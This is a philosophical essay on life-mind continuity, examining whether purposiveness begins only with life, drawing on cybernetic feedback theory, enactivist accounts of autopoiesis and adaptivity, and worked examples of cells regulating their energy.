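# Life-mind continuity and whether it leaves a threshold at life

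## Purposes in living things and in machines

Life-mind continuity is a family of claims that mind shares its basic organization with life. Its defenders think a bacterium swimming towards sugar already has, in a simpler form, whatever makes a person's actions purposive. "Purposive" here means directed at an outcome, and so able to succeed or fail, as when the bacterium reaches the sugar or misses it. Oest (2024) recounts in *Life-mind continuity* that the idea took hold when researchers came to see complexity and self-organization as crucial in both biology and cognitive science, and biologists have since reported signs of cognition in bacteria, fungi and plants.

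Many people who think life and mind are continuous also think that only living things have purposes of their own. If they are right, thermostats, robots and language models have none, however capable they become. The two views don't contradict each other, but they are in tension, because the second requires a difference of kind and the first makes such differences less important.

That insistence is partly a reaction to an older view that some machines are purposive in exactly the sense that animals are. This view is based on feedback control, an engineering technique.

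### Feedback control

A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room and compares it with the desired setting. When the room is too cold, the thermostat opens the furnace damper or increases the flow of fuel oil, and when the room is too warm, it cuts the flow back. It then measures the new temperature and repeats the process. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the thermostat this way in *Cybernetics* (1948), alongside James Watt's governor, in which two spinning balls rise as a steam engine speeds up and so close its intake valves. Engineers call such feedback negative because the correction opposes what the system is already doing.

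Peter Asaro, in a historical essay on the field, describes the arrangement as a causal loop. An action has an effect, information about the effect returns to the mechanism, and the mechanism calculates its next action from the remaining distance to a preset goal. A heater on a timer has no such loop, since it runs for an hour each morning whether the house is freezing or already warm.

Algebra from Wiener's book shows the benefit of feedback. A motor multiplies the drive it receives, Y, by A, and feedback subtracts the output, scaled by a factor λ, from the input X. The drive is then Y = X − λAY, so the output is AY = X · A/(1 + λA). With λ = 1 and A = 10, the output is about 0.91 of X. If the motor weakens so that A falls to 5, the output drops only to about 0.83 of X, whereas without feedback it would have halved. This steadiness under changing conditions is much of the reason people are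 tempted to describe such devices as aiming at something.

Feedback can also fail when the correction comes late or is too strong. The system overshoots, then overcorrects in the other direction. For a motor that only delays its input by a fixed time, Wiener put the limit on feedback strength at 1; above that, each late correction is larger than the error it responds to, and the swings grow. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house swing violently. Wiener compared these swings to the tremor of patients with an injured cerebellum, whose hands shake when they reach for something.

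### The proposal of 1943

Five years before that book, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, had defined teleological behavior in terms of error correction. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist and Julian Bigelow was an engineer. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to estimate where an aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

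Rosenblueth and his co-authors studied any object purely through its output and the relation of that output to its input, leaving out its inner structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and they defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with some other object or event. They did not think that all machines qualify. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any particular final state. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but the gun can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does qualify, because signals from the target steer it. They reserved the word "teleological", the traditional term for explanation by ends, for behaviour like the torpedo's, in which the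 remaining error relative to the goal controls what the object does next.

They were not entirely consistent about whether purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback. They wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but they also described purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick to be corrected on the way. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests reconciling the two claims by distinguishing the strike, in which a signal from the goal only starts the movement, from teleological behaviour, in which such signals go on adjusting it.

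Above this point, the classification ranks behaviour by how many predictions it requires. An amoeba follows a source without anticipating where it will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which takes one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and shooting with a bow takes more. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought people might differ from other mammals in how many orders of prediction they can manage. The same ranking applies to machines, and whether something is made of protein or metal makes no difference to how its behaviour is classified.

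The thermostat is now the standard example in this debate, but the 1943 essay does not mention it. Nahas finds that the psychologist Howard Warren and the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry were already discussing in 1916 and 1917 whether self-regulating devices of this sort could count as purposive.

The comparison of animals with machines produced a hypothesis that physiologists could test. If a machine chasing a light has undamped feedback, it will swing past the light by more each time and finally miss it. A patient with cerebellar damage spills a glass of water in a very similar way when lifting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues conjectured from this likeness that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. A fruitful analogy is some evidence that two things work alike in the respect compared, but much weaker evidence that they are alike in every respect that matters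 to having a purpose.

Critics soon argued that the definition was too broad. Nahas reports two examples that the philosopher Richard Taylor gave in 1950, a roulette wheel with a weight on it and a clock that happens to break down at midnight on the first of January. Each reaches a definite final condition. Requiring error correction would exclude the clock, since nothing about midnight guided it there. But Rosenblueth and Wiener replied by widening the classification to include the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle. An older example of Perry's is harder to handle. Someone can search a whole house for a pin when there are none in it, and then no signal from the goal can be guiding the search. In that case, whatever sets the goal must lie in the searcher, and the 1943 method did not involve looking there.

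### Starting from the organism

Rosenblueth and colleagues granted that the inner workings of organisms and machines differ deeply. They said that whether the two should always be studied by the same method might depend on whether either group has a qualitatively distinct characteristic that the other lacks. They thought none had been found so far.

The rival approach claims to have found one in the way an organism keeps itself going. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that even a single cell is both free to act and bound by need, and he accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with having one. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing, meaning that their processes make the components that keep those processes running. Varela later combined this biology with Jonas's philosophy,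 as did Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo after him. Di Paolo added adaptivity, a system's capacity to detect that it is nearing the limits of its existence and to turn back. Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo are the central figures of what this report calls enactivism. The term is also used more broadly, and Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, distinguish this branch from others that stress the interplay of organism and environment without giving self-production special importance.

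According to Villalobos and Ward, the autopoietic theory that Maturana himself continued to defend treats living things like any other part of nature, with no goals and nothing that is good or bad for them. He and the enactivists agreed about how organisms work but disagreed about whether organisms have purposes, so the enactivists need an argument that working in this way gives organisms purposes.

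Some defenders of life-mind continuity hold that organisms have intrinsic purposes and machines do not. A knife is for cutting only because people make and use it to cut. Its purpose is extrinsic, given to it by a designer or user. An intrinsic purpose arises from the system's own organization. Nahas traces the distinction to Aristotle and Kant, who both thought intrinsic purpose characteristic of organisms. Kant located it in the way the parts of a living body are means and ends for one another. Thompson contrasts a living cell, which determines its own activity, with an automatic bank machine, which people design and control from outside.

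The word "intrinsic" can mislead readers because this literature uses it in two senses. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues called their torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because the goal plays a part in how it operates, which isn't true of a gun. Enactivists use the word to describe where a goal came from. In their sense, the torpedo's purpose is entirely extrinsic, because the goal of sinking the ship came from the navy.

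### Purposes, wants and feelings

Something can have a purpose without wanting anything, and wanting is not the same as feeling. Arguments in this area often move from one of these to another without justification.

Perry's work helps explain the gap between purposes and wants. He distinguished several ways a system can adjust to its surroundings. It can hold an equilibrium, as a thermostat does, establish a new one, as a growing organism does, or prepare for a disturbance in advance. In each case an external change causes a response, and the result stays constant. Perry saw no point in adding that the response occurs *for the sake of* the result. He thought the phrase became useful only with learning. An animal that fails, tries something else and keeps what works must have some standing propensity that keeps it trying and determines what counts as success, and it has other, replaceable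 propensities that serve as means.

Perry reserved purpose in the full sense for this case. "Wanting" is a better name for it, because it leaves "purpose" for the simpler cases, which are the ones people disagree about. Nahas complains that Perry never made clear what the standing propensity was, and he has a point, because the term often stands in for "trying" or "impulse" without explaining either. But the learning animal still differs from a thermostat. A thermostat has one fixed response to each kind of error, whereas the animal keeps the same end while changing its means, which it selects because they lead to that end.

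Whether a system has purposes is a separate question from whether it has conscious feelings. Oest points out that "mind" in discussions of continuity sometimes means cognition and sometimes sentience, the capacity to feel, and that enactivists disagree about which comes with life. In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson credited every living thing with a minimal form of cognition and placed sentience later in evolution, with nervous systems, though he has since revised his view of sentience. Tom Froese and Di Paolo have held that even cognition requires a nervous system. So an enactivist can say that a bacterium has purposes of its own but no experience. Likewise, if a thermostat feels nothing, that does not settle whether it has a purpose. The dispute about machines and organisms is mainly about purposes and wants, but feeling becomes relevant when someone argues that nothing can matter to a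 system without experience.

### Whether the scale stops at life

Even if purposiveness increases smoothly from bacteria to humans, it doesn't follow that it keeps decreasing smoothly in things simpler than bacteria, or that such things have none.

On a continuum view, living and non-living things differ only in the degree to which they have purposes. A thermostat might have purposes to a very small degree, and a bacterium to a greater degree. On a threshold view, there is a break. The version at issue here places the break at life, so that nothing non-living has purposes of its own to any degree. Villalobos and Ward attribute roughly this position to enactivists, who take it that "all living beings, and only living beings" have purposes, agency and norms. This position is compatible with any amount of variation in degree among living things.

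If purposiveness begins with life and comes in degrees, the simplest living things could have either very little of it or a substantial amount. If they have very little, they have hardly more than a thermostat, and it matters little exactly where purposiveness begins. If they have a substantial amount, a bacterium already differs greatly from even the most sophisticated machine, which has none. Enactivists usually write as though the simplest living things have a substantial amount.

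Everyone in this dispute accepts that some things have no purposes at all. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues put clocks and roulette wheels in that group and began their scale of purpose at goal-directed behaviour, which some machines show. Anyone who begins the scale lower has to decide what to do about rivers, lightning and candle flames. Villalobos and Ward offer these as things that nobody credits with purposes, although a flame does keep itself burning as long as it has wax and oxygen. On the threshold view, the flame has no purposes because it isn't alive. It is harder on that view to separate a torpedo from a bacterium, since both correct their course by signals from outside and, on the 1943 classification, behave in much the same way.

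The question is whether a scale that is smooth from bacterium to human stops at life, with everything non-living at zero. It might, if having a purpose of one's own consists in being alive. But the line might instead fall at some feature of organization that every living thing has and that a machine could in principle have too. The thermostat would then be at zero because it lacks that feature, which other non-living things might have.

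## What "continuous" means and what it leaves open

Whether purposiveness stops at life depends partly on what people mean when they call life and mind continuous. They use the word for several claims, only some of which concern non-living things.

### Godfrey-Smith, Clark and Thompson

The standard formulations come from a 1994 essay by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith on Herbert Spencer and John Dewey, which Oest examines closely. Weak continuity is the claim that anything with a mind is alive, although some living things have no mind. Strong continuity is the claim that life and mind share an abstract pattern, and that the functional properties characteristic of mind are "an enriched version" of those fundamental to life. Methodological continuity is closer to advice for researchers. It holds that they must understand the role the mind plays within whole living systems in order to understand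 the mind. Someone could follow this advice and still think that a computer might have a mind, just as someone can study birds to learn about flight without doubting that aeroplanes fly.

In *Mindware* (2001), Andy Clark restated strong continuity as a claim about concepts. He wrote that it would be true if understanding the organization of life turned out to require concepts like self-organization, circular processes and autopoiesis, and if the same concepts proved central to a scientific understanding of the mind. Many later writers treat this as a more concrete version of Godfrey-Smith's claim, but Oest argues that neither claim implies the other. Physicists use the concept of a wave for both sound and light, but light is not an enriched form of sound. Conversely, properties might change so much on the way from life to mind that the old concepts would no longer help much. Shared concepts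 also leave largely open where life's special status ends. Self-organization is on Clark's list, yet Wheeler (2011), in *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, counts lasers and certain chemical reactions among the usual examples of it.

Thompson's "deep continuity", from *Mind in Life* (2007), starts from almost the same words as strong continuity but goes further. He writes that mind is life-like and also that "life is mind-like". According to Wheeler, Thompson adds a phenomenological dimension, which concerns experience as the subject lives it. Following Jonas, Thompson holds that some concepts needed to understand human experience apply to life itself. One is needful freedom, the combination of freedom and dependence that Jonas saw in every cell. Another is immanent purposiveness, Thompson's preferred name for intrinsic purpose. Prokop, in *Hans Jonas and the phenomenological continuity of life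 and mind*, calls this addition the "phenomenological life-mind continuity thesis".

The addition makes a big difference to the question about machines. Strong continuity leaves open which properties life and mind share, so purpose could be one of them or could appear later. Thompson includes purpose among the shared properties. He also holds, as Oest reports, that all living things, and only living things, have minds. Both claims need arguments beyond the general idea of enrichment, and Wheeler thinks that Thompson's way of relating self-production, cognition and life rules out the most plausible form of deep continuity.

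### Shared properties and shared members

Oest recommends separating two questions: whether life and mind have properties in common, which he calls the categorical question, and whether the same things are alive and have minds, which he calls the extensional question. Dolphins and sharks share a streamlined shape, but no animal is both a dolphin and a shark. In a stock example from philosophy, all animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa, but having a heart is a different property from having kidneys.

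Godfrey-Smith moves too quickly from one question to the other. He reasoned that if the pattern characteristic of mind includes the pattern characteristic of life, anything that thinks must have "a lot of what it takes to be alive". But something can have a lot of what it takes to be alive without being alive, just as a bicycle has a lot of what it takes to be a motorcycle without being one.

Strong continuity entails weak continuity only with the extra premise that the shared features alone are enough to make something alive. Suppose that being alive takes features *a*, *b* and *c*, and that having a mind takes richer versions of *a* and *b*, plus a further feature *d*. Mind then shares a pattern with life and enriches it, as strong continuity requires. Yet something with *d* and the richer *a* and *b*, but without *c*, would have a mind without being alive.

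Godfrey-Smith later noticed the ambiguity and said he had meant a version of strong continuity that does imply the weak one. Other writers are divided on whether strong continuity implies weak continuity. In *Sociality and the life–mind continuity thesis*, Froese and Di Paolo combine the two claims in one sentence, saying that mind "is prefigured in life", which is about shared properties, and that mind "belongs to life", which is about membership. Wanja Wiese and Karl Friston, who approach continuity through Friston's free-energy theory of the brain, endorse strong continuity but deny that it makes life necessary for mind. Oest thinks the two pairs disagree partly because they mean different versions of strong continuity.

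Even weak continuity doesn't imply the threshold at life, because it is about minds and the threshold is about purposes. If purposes don't require a mind, a person could think that only living things have minds and also that a thermostat has a purpose of its own. Getting from weak continuity to the threshold requires arguing that having a purpose of one's own is already a minimal form of mind. Thompson can argue this because he defines minimal cognition as sense-making, in which a system treats things as better or worse by a norm that comes from its own continued existence. A critic who doesn't accept that definition has no reason to accept the argument.

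The known cases fit weak continuity well. In the later paper *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith observes that every uncontested example of a system with a mind is alive. The contested examples are mostly simple animals, and nearly all of them are alive too, except for sophisticated AI systems. He adds that every known organism with a metabolism does something at least "proto-cognitive": it senses events and responds to them in ways that help keep it alive.

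This is decent evidence of a close connection, but weak evidence about what non-living things could be like. Until recently, nobody had built a candidate for having a mind, so almost everything in the sample was a product of evolution. The overlap could reflect how minds have come about so far. Oest similarly warns that life and mind could have the same members for contingent reasons, such as environmental conditions, rather than because of a shared property.

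### Which options allow a non-living mind

Oest sets out four ways in which life and mind might overlap. The names are his.

| Option | What it claims | Does it allow a non-living mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-limited cognition | Everything with a mind is alive, and some living things have no mind | No |
| Psycho-limited life | Everything alive has a mind, and some things with minds are not alive | Yes |
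| Bio-cognitive co-occurrence | Exactly the same things are alive and have minds | No |
| Bio-cognitive independence | Life and mind overlap in time, but each can occur without the other | Yes, at least for a time |

Bio-limited cognition is the membership claim that weak continuity makes. Psycho-limited life reverses it, treating life as a special case of mind. This would suit panpsychists, who think mind is present throughout nature, better than it would suit most defenders of life-mind continuity.

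Independence is harder to classify because it has several versions. In the version Oest thinks is most popular, life begins before cognition, but cognition could outlast life. Applied to a single individual, this would let a person's mind continue in some other form after the body had died. The reverse version, in which mind can come before life, supports the idea that a machine with no living past could have a mind, but the first version does not.

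Which options are available depends on how many of life's properties mind has. If mind has all of them, anything with a mind is alive, and only bio-limited cognition and co-occurrence remain possible. If mind has only some of them, all four options remain possible. Shared properties therefore imply a line at life only if mind has all the properties that make something alive. Oest combines the options on membership with different answers about shared properties to get thirteen possible versions of continuity.

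Whether mind has all of life's properties or only some of them can matter in practice. Suppose that metabolic turnover, the constant replacement of a body's materials, is one of the properties that define life. If mind has all of these properties, impaired turnover might affect cognition as such. If mind has only some of them, turnover may accompany cognition in every actual organism without being part of it. Oest suggests that views which agree on exactly which things have minds could still disagree about whether cognition needs processes like turnover to work properly.

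The biggest gap in strong continuity is what "enriched" means. The idea depends on enrichment, but Oest finds no account of it in the literature. An account would have to explain how one abstract property can be present in both a bacterium and a person and yet differ so much between them. Without one, it's hard to say what would count against strong continuity. Godfrey-Smith did suggest one test, which is that strong continuity is inconsistent with any view on which thought requires language. In *Toward Genuine Continuity of Life and Mind*, Stillwaggon (2005) replies that such a view might be made consistent with strong continuity, though she thinks a theory of thought that does without language fits much better.

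### Continuity among living things

The claim that purposiveness comes in degrees from bacteria to people compares living things with one another, and is different from the claim that life and mind are continuous. Oest separates both from what he calls life–life continuity, which concerns the organic side of living things. An example is gradual evolution, in which small changes in gene frequency build up over long periods. He calls the corresponding claim about cognition "mind–mind continuity", and it goes back to Darwin's comparisons between people and other animals.

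Claims of continuity also differ in what they compare. One can compare species alive today, trace the evolution of a lineage, follow a single organism from egg to adult, or look at how simple and complex abilities fit together in one mature organism. Continuity in one of these comparisons does not guarantee continuity in another. For example, if every intermediate species had died out, there would be a wide gap between the survivors but none in their evolutionary history.

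None of these comparisons includes anything non-living. Evidence of cognition in bacteria, fungi and plants extends the scale down to the simplest organisms, but it can't show whether the scale ends there or continues into non-living things.

### Gradual development and differences in kind

A dispute about human minds bears on whether gradual change can produce a sharp line. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed radical enactivism separately from the enactivism of Varela, Thompson and Di Paolo. They hold that basic cognition has no content, meaning nothing in it can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. In their view, content arises only in creatures that have mastered social practices with public norms for using symbols, and as far as they can tell, only humans have fully done so. They say this change, which they call a "kink", makes human minds different in kind, even though evolution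 led up to them without any gap.

Moyal-Sharrock, in *From Deed to Word* (2019), objects that enactivists have to show continuity "ontogenetically, phylogenetically and logically", and that the kink undermines that continuity. If the development was seamless, and other species might have developed the same way under other conditions, she sees no reason to call the result different in kind. She regards language as a further extension of action. She also thinks animals already do some of what Hutto and Myin reserve for people. Small male fall field crickets produce courtship calls that misrepresent their size. Vervet monkeys bark for a leopard, cough for an eagle and chutter for a snake, and none of these sounds resembles the animal it stands for.

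Oest presents Myin and Jasper van den Herik's (2021) reply that new capacities can be "categorically different" from earlier ones without any inexplicable jump in the processes that produced them. On their view, a monkey's call can be specific to leopards without making a claim about leopards, because monkeys have no practice of judging calls true or false. A further reply, *Keeping cognition kinky*, argues that content needs a special kind of explanation, one that does more than describe how older abilities became more elaborate.

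On the general point, I think radical enactivists have the better argument.

A gradual development can still produce a result that differs from its beginning in more than degree. When a crew builds a bridge metre by metre, for example, nobody can use it to cross the river until the last metre is in place.

Moyal-Sharrock has a stronger case when she disputes how different the result is. She complains that another theorist, Terrence Deacon, "stacks the cards" by defining language as necessarily symbolic, and one could make the same complaint about a definition of content that requires a practice of judging truth. Whether a cricket's misleading call counts as a false representation then depends mostly on how content is defined.

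The same reasoning applies to the origin of life. Even if the first living things arose through many small chemical steps, purposes could have appeared only when a particular organization was complete. Enactivists who want a threshold at life need this to be possible, so they can't also argue that gradual development rules out differences in kind. But the possibility doesn't establish a threshold, because many gradual processes produce nothing new in kind. Enactivists also have to identify what the completed organization had that earlier stages lacked.

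### Degrees with a floor

Ordinary adjectives show that purposiveness can come in degrees even if some things have none. Kennedy and McNally (2005), in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat an adjective such as "expensive" as relating an object to a degree on a scale, here a scale of cost. Calling something expensive means that its cost meets a standard, which depends on what the speaker is comparing it with. The Mars Pathfinder mission, for example, was cheap for a space mission but very expensive compared with other things named "Pathfinder", such as compasses and mountain bikes.

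Other adjectives have standards that don't shift in this way. To be "empty", a thing must have no contents. Kennedy and McNally also distinguish open scales, which have neither a minimum nor a maximum, from partly closed scales, which have one of them, and closed scales, which have both. In *Scale structure*, Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht contrast minimum-standard and maximum-standard adjectives, such as "wet", "dirty" and "straight", with "tall" and "expensive".

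A minimum-standard adjective applies to anything that has some of the property. If *w*(*x*) is the amount of moisture on *x*, then *x* is wet when *w*(*x*) > 0. A soaked towel is wetter than a damp one, but both are wet, while a dry towel isn't wet at all. "Bent" works similarly, since a rod can be more or less bent but a perfectly straight one isn't bent at all. By contrast, *x* is tall when its height exceeds a standard set by the comparison, and no particular height marks where tallness begins.

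If "purposive" works like "tall", a thermostat might count as purposive next to a stone but not next to a dog, and there would be little point in looking for where purposes begin. If it works like "wet", there is a definite minimum, and anything below it has no purpose. Defenders of a threshold at life need something like the second reading. They can't establish it from the grammar of adjectives, because how people use a word is an unreliable guide to the property it stands for. For instance, costs have a natural minimum at zero, but people call things "cheap" that aren't free.

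A property that comes in degrees has a floor where whatever it consists in runs out. A towel's wetness reaches its floor when the towel has no water left, but things other than towels can also have water. For purposiveness to have its floor at life, whatever it consists in would have to run out exactly where life does.

### Three shapes at the edge of life

Suppose we line up systems by how close they come to being alive, from a stone through increasingly lifelike chemistry to the simplest cell, and then on to animals. Let *s* be a system's position on the line, *e* the position where life begins, and *p*(*s*) the amount of purposiveness at *s*. Above *e*, purposiveness rises smoothly. At *e*, it could behave in at least three ways that are compatible with a threshold at life.

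If *p*(*s*) is **undefined below the edge**, it has no value, not even zero, when *s* is less than *e*. It makes no sense to ask how happy an unmarried person's marriage is, and it might similarly make no sense to ask how purposive a thermostat is. A defender of this view has to explain why people can easily describe a thermostat as succeeding or failing at keeping a room warm. The usual explanation is that it is really the people who installed the thermostat who succeed or fail.

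**Falling to zero.** *p*(*s*) is zero up to *e* and then rises from zero, as *s* − *e* does. Wetness behaves like this. If mind does too, a bacterium might be much closer to a thermostat than to a dog.

**Jumping at the edge.** Here *p*(*s*) is zero below *e*, but the simplest living thing already has a substantial amount of purposiveness, *m*, and above the edge *p*(*s*) = *m* + (*s* − *e*). Taxi fares often work this way. Someone who takes no taxi pays nothing, but even the shortest ride costs the base fare, and the price then rises with distance. This shape fits the way enactivists usually write about bacteria. It also requires the most explanation, since something has to account for *m*. If the edge of life is itself blurred, the jump may be a steep slope.

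The amounts of purposiveness that the second and third shapes assign to a living thing always differ by *m*. A dog is therefore more purposive than a bacterium by the same amount on both, and the first shape is compatible with either pattern above the edge. So we can't decide between the three by measuring how much living things differ from one another. Those measurements also wouldn't exclude a fourth possibility, in which *p*(*s*) is above zero before life begins and some non-living things have a little purpose.

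Calling purposiveness "continuous" doesn't settle which of the shapes it has either. The function √*x* is continuous wherever it has a real value, but it has no real value for negative numbers. Oest doubts that the mathematical sense applies to life and mind, and he finds little discussion of what the word should mean there. The most direct treatment he knows of is by Di Paolo and colleagues (2017), who take continuity to rule out fully independent new levels that appear suddenly, without an account of how they are grounded in other levels. On that reading, a jump is compatible with continuity if it can be explained.

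Continuity is a reason to doubt that human purposes have nothing in common with what bacteria do, but it is no reason to doubt that a machine could have purposes, unless the thesis already includes the claim that only living things can have them. Including that claim would put the line at life without justifying it. Justifying it requires a feature that is necessary for having purposes and that only living things have. For the line to be sharp as well, the feature can't come in degrees. The enactivists' main candidate is self-production.

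## Self-production as an all-or-nothing condition, regulation as a graded one

*Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela 1980) claims that a physical system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic. Maturana and Varela also held that a system is either autopoietic or not, so self-production could supply the sharp line that a threshold at life needs. But enactivists came to think that autopoiesis alone explains too little about purposes, and they added a second condition, regulation, which comes in degrees.

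### The definition of autopoiesis

Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organization from its structure. The organization is the set of relations that make it a certain kind of system, and the structure is the material and arrangement that realize those relations at a given time. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, illustrates the difference with a cow named Bessie, who was once a calf and now gives milk. Her structure has changed a great deal, but her organization as a living thing is the same.

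They define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produce components. The components must interact and change in ways that continually regenerate the network that produced them. They must also make the network a distinct unit in space by determining its boundary. Thompson, following Di Paolo, calls these requirements self-production and self-distinction.

A cell meets both conditions. Its DNA helps specify its proteins, and many of those proteins are enzymes, which speed up the reactions that build more proteins, fats and DNA. Smaller molecules affect how fast each reaction runs. If production stopped, the cell's components would break down and nothing would replace them. Some of the products form the membrane, a boundary that holds the reacting molecules close enough together to keep reacting.

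A running car also contains processes that depend on one another. The engine drives a pump, for instance, and the pump delivers the fuel that keeps the engine turning. But these processes do not make the car's pistons, tyres or pumps. A factory made those, by processes independent of how the car works, so the car fails the first clause. Maturana and Varela call such machines allopoietic because they produce something other than themselves.

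A crystal is a distinct unit and can form without a factory. The position of its parts in a lattice makes it the kind of crystal it is. It lasts because those parts stay where they are, whereas a cell lasts because it keeps replacing its parts. The parts of a crystal don't produce any parts, so it fails the first clause too.

Autocatalytic reactions, in which a substance speeds up its own production, show why the definition needs a second clause. In a test tube, such a reaction keeps regenerating the substance that drives it, but it didn't make the glass that holds it together. Maturana and Varela therefore deny that autocatalysis is enough for autopoiesis.

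They also deny that autopoiesis can arise gradually: "either a system is an autopoietic system or it is not". They argue that the system exists only as the unit that this organization forms, so before the network closes there is no weaker version of that unit, only something else, such as a loose mixture of reactions. The mixture is halfway to autopoiesis only for an observer who compares it with the finished system. The definition makes the boundary sharp, but it leaves open how much of itself a network has to make, and every cell takes in some of its molecules ready-made.

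### Why being alive is too coarse a norm

Enactivists treat an organism's continued existence as a norm for what it does, although Maturana and Varela had denied that organisms have purposes. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Varela used Jonas's philosophy to connect self-production directly with value. In 2005 Di Paolo objected that self-production alone gives an organism only one norm, to be alive rather than not. As long as the organism is alive, nothing can be better or worse for it by that norm.

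His example is an animal that falls off a cliff. It keeps producing its own components until it hits the ground, so if self-production is the only standard, nothing has gone wrong during the fall. Illness raises the same difficulty, since a feverish dog and a healthy one are equally autopoietic.

This matters for the enactivists' favourite example, the bacterium that swims towards sugar. Suppose it can survive in both a weak and a strong sugar solution. It produces itself in both, so its autopoiesis gives it no reason to prefer the strong one.

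A defender could answer that more sugar gives the bacterium a better chance of living longer. That may be true, but it is an observer's forecast, made by comparing possible futures. For more sugar to be better from the bacterium's own point of view, something in the bacterium has to be sensitive to the difference now. The definition of autopoiesis doesn't require this sensitivity.

Thompson describes simple chemical systems, such as a small bubble whose membrane catalyses its own production but which has no network of reactions inside. The bubble regenerates itself and marks itself off from its surroundings, yet it has nothing like a metabolism and doesn't direct its behaviour towards anything. Thompson and others conclude that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient.

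### Adaptivity

Di Paolo's remedy starts from the set of states in which a system can go on existing, the edge of which is its viability boundary. Adaptivity is a system's capacity to regulate its states and its relation to the environment, at least in some circumstances. When its state is close enough to the boundary, the system must distinguish tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and it must act to bring the first kind closer to the second or turn it into the second. This keeps the system from reaching the boundary while still moving outwards.

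The phrase "in some circumstances" means that a cell can count as adaptive even if it can cope with changes in its food supply but not with heat. The definition also covers two ways of responding, since a cell short of food can slow its own reactions or swim somewhere else.

Regulation in this sense differs from robustness, the ability to survive a range of disturbances. A thick-walled cell that survived a salty environment for a long time without registering the change would be robust but not adaptive.

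Di Paolo calls adaptivity graded because it makes finer distinctions than "alive or not". Two states can both lie inside the viability boundary, yet one may be worse because an organism in that state is heading towards the boundary. By this standard, the animal falling from the cliff is already in trouble, and being ill can be worse than being well. Organisms also differ in how adaptive they are, since one can detect more kinds of danger than another, detect them sooner, or respond in more ways.

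Di Paolo also uses adaptivity to explain behaviour and agency. An organism and its environment always affect each other, as do a stone and the river it lies in. He reserves agency for systems that regulate these exchanges to stay viable. On this account, leaning into the wind to stay upright is a person's own behaviour, while being blown down the street is not.

This is a substantial change to the original theory. Maturana and Varela thought that regulation belonged to an observer's or designer's description and did not refer to an actual process in the autopoietic organization. Di Paolo needs regulation to be something the organism does, because otherwise the bacterium's preference would exist only in an observer's description.

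Thompson holds that a physical system is a living individual if and only if it is both autopoietic and adaptive, and that this combination makes it purposive. Autopoiesis is then a minimum requirement, and differences of degree come from adaptivity. This makes it harder to claim that purposiveness jumps to a substantial amount as soon as life begins, because the simplest adaptive cell might be only slightly adaptive, and a self-producing bubble with no adaptivity has no purposes at all on Thompson's account. Enactivists who want to defend such a jump would have to show that even the slightest adaptivity adds a lot of purposiveness to a self-producing system.

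### A cell running out of energy

Suppose that a cell stores 10 units of energy, uses 2 units a minute and takes in 1. Its viability boundary is at zero, where it can no longer power the reactions that maintain it. After *t* minutes its store is

*E*(*t*) = 10 + (1 − 2)*t* = 10 − *t*,

so it reaches the boundary in 10 minutes.

One cell merely tolerates the shortage. After nine minutes it has 1 unit left and still behaves exactly as it did in the first minute. It remains autopoietic until its store runs out. If it started with 20 units, it would last 20 minutes but be no more adaptive.

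A second cell detects after four minutes, with 6 units left, that its store is falling, and it moves to a place where it takes in 3 units a minute. If we ignore the journey, its store now grows by 3 − 2 = 1 unit a minute and is back to 10 four minutes later. The cell has distinguished a tendency towards the boundary from one away from it and has replaced the first with the second, as Di Paolo's definition requires. If it had taken in only 1.5 units a minute in the new place, its store would still have fallen by half a unit a minute. That tendency would have been closer to a safe one, but the cell would have needed to act again before its store ran out.

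The journey shows why adaptivity comes in degrees. If swimming raises the cell's energy use from 2 to 3 units a minute while its intake stays at 1, the cell loses 2 units a minute as it swims. A cell that notices the shortage after one minute has 9 units left and can swim for almost four and a half minutes, while one that notices after eight minutes has 2 units left, enough for almost one minute. Both can regulate their relation to the environment, but the first can reach food much farther away.

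A cell can survive without being adaptive, however. Imagine a third cell that starts by using 2 units a minute, like the others, but whose reactions slow as its fuel becomes scarce, so that it always uses a fifth of its store each minute. With an intake of 1 unit a minute, its store falls towards 5 units, where use equals intake, and never reaches zero. The cell is safe without having detected or corrected anything. On Di Paolo's definition it isn't adaptive, unless the slowing of its reactions counts as a way of distinguishing one tendency from another. It is hard to say exactly how much machinery a cell needs to draw such a distinction.

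The same arithmetic could describe a robot with a battery. If the cell has a purpose of its own and the robot doesn't, something other than these numbers must explain the difference. An enactivist would say it is that the cell uses its energy to make itself.

### What a bacterium responds to

Real bacteria provide a test of how much an organism's pursuit of food depends on its own state. *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its thread-like tails, called flagella. Rotating them one way drives the cell forward in a fairly straight run, and rotating them the other way makes it tumble and face a random new direction. The cell compares the current concentration of an attractant with the recent concentration, keeps running if it is rising, and otherwise tumbles. This process, called chemotaxis, brings the cell closer to the source on average.

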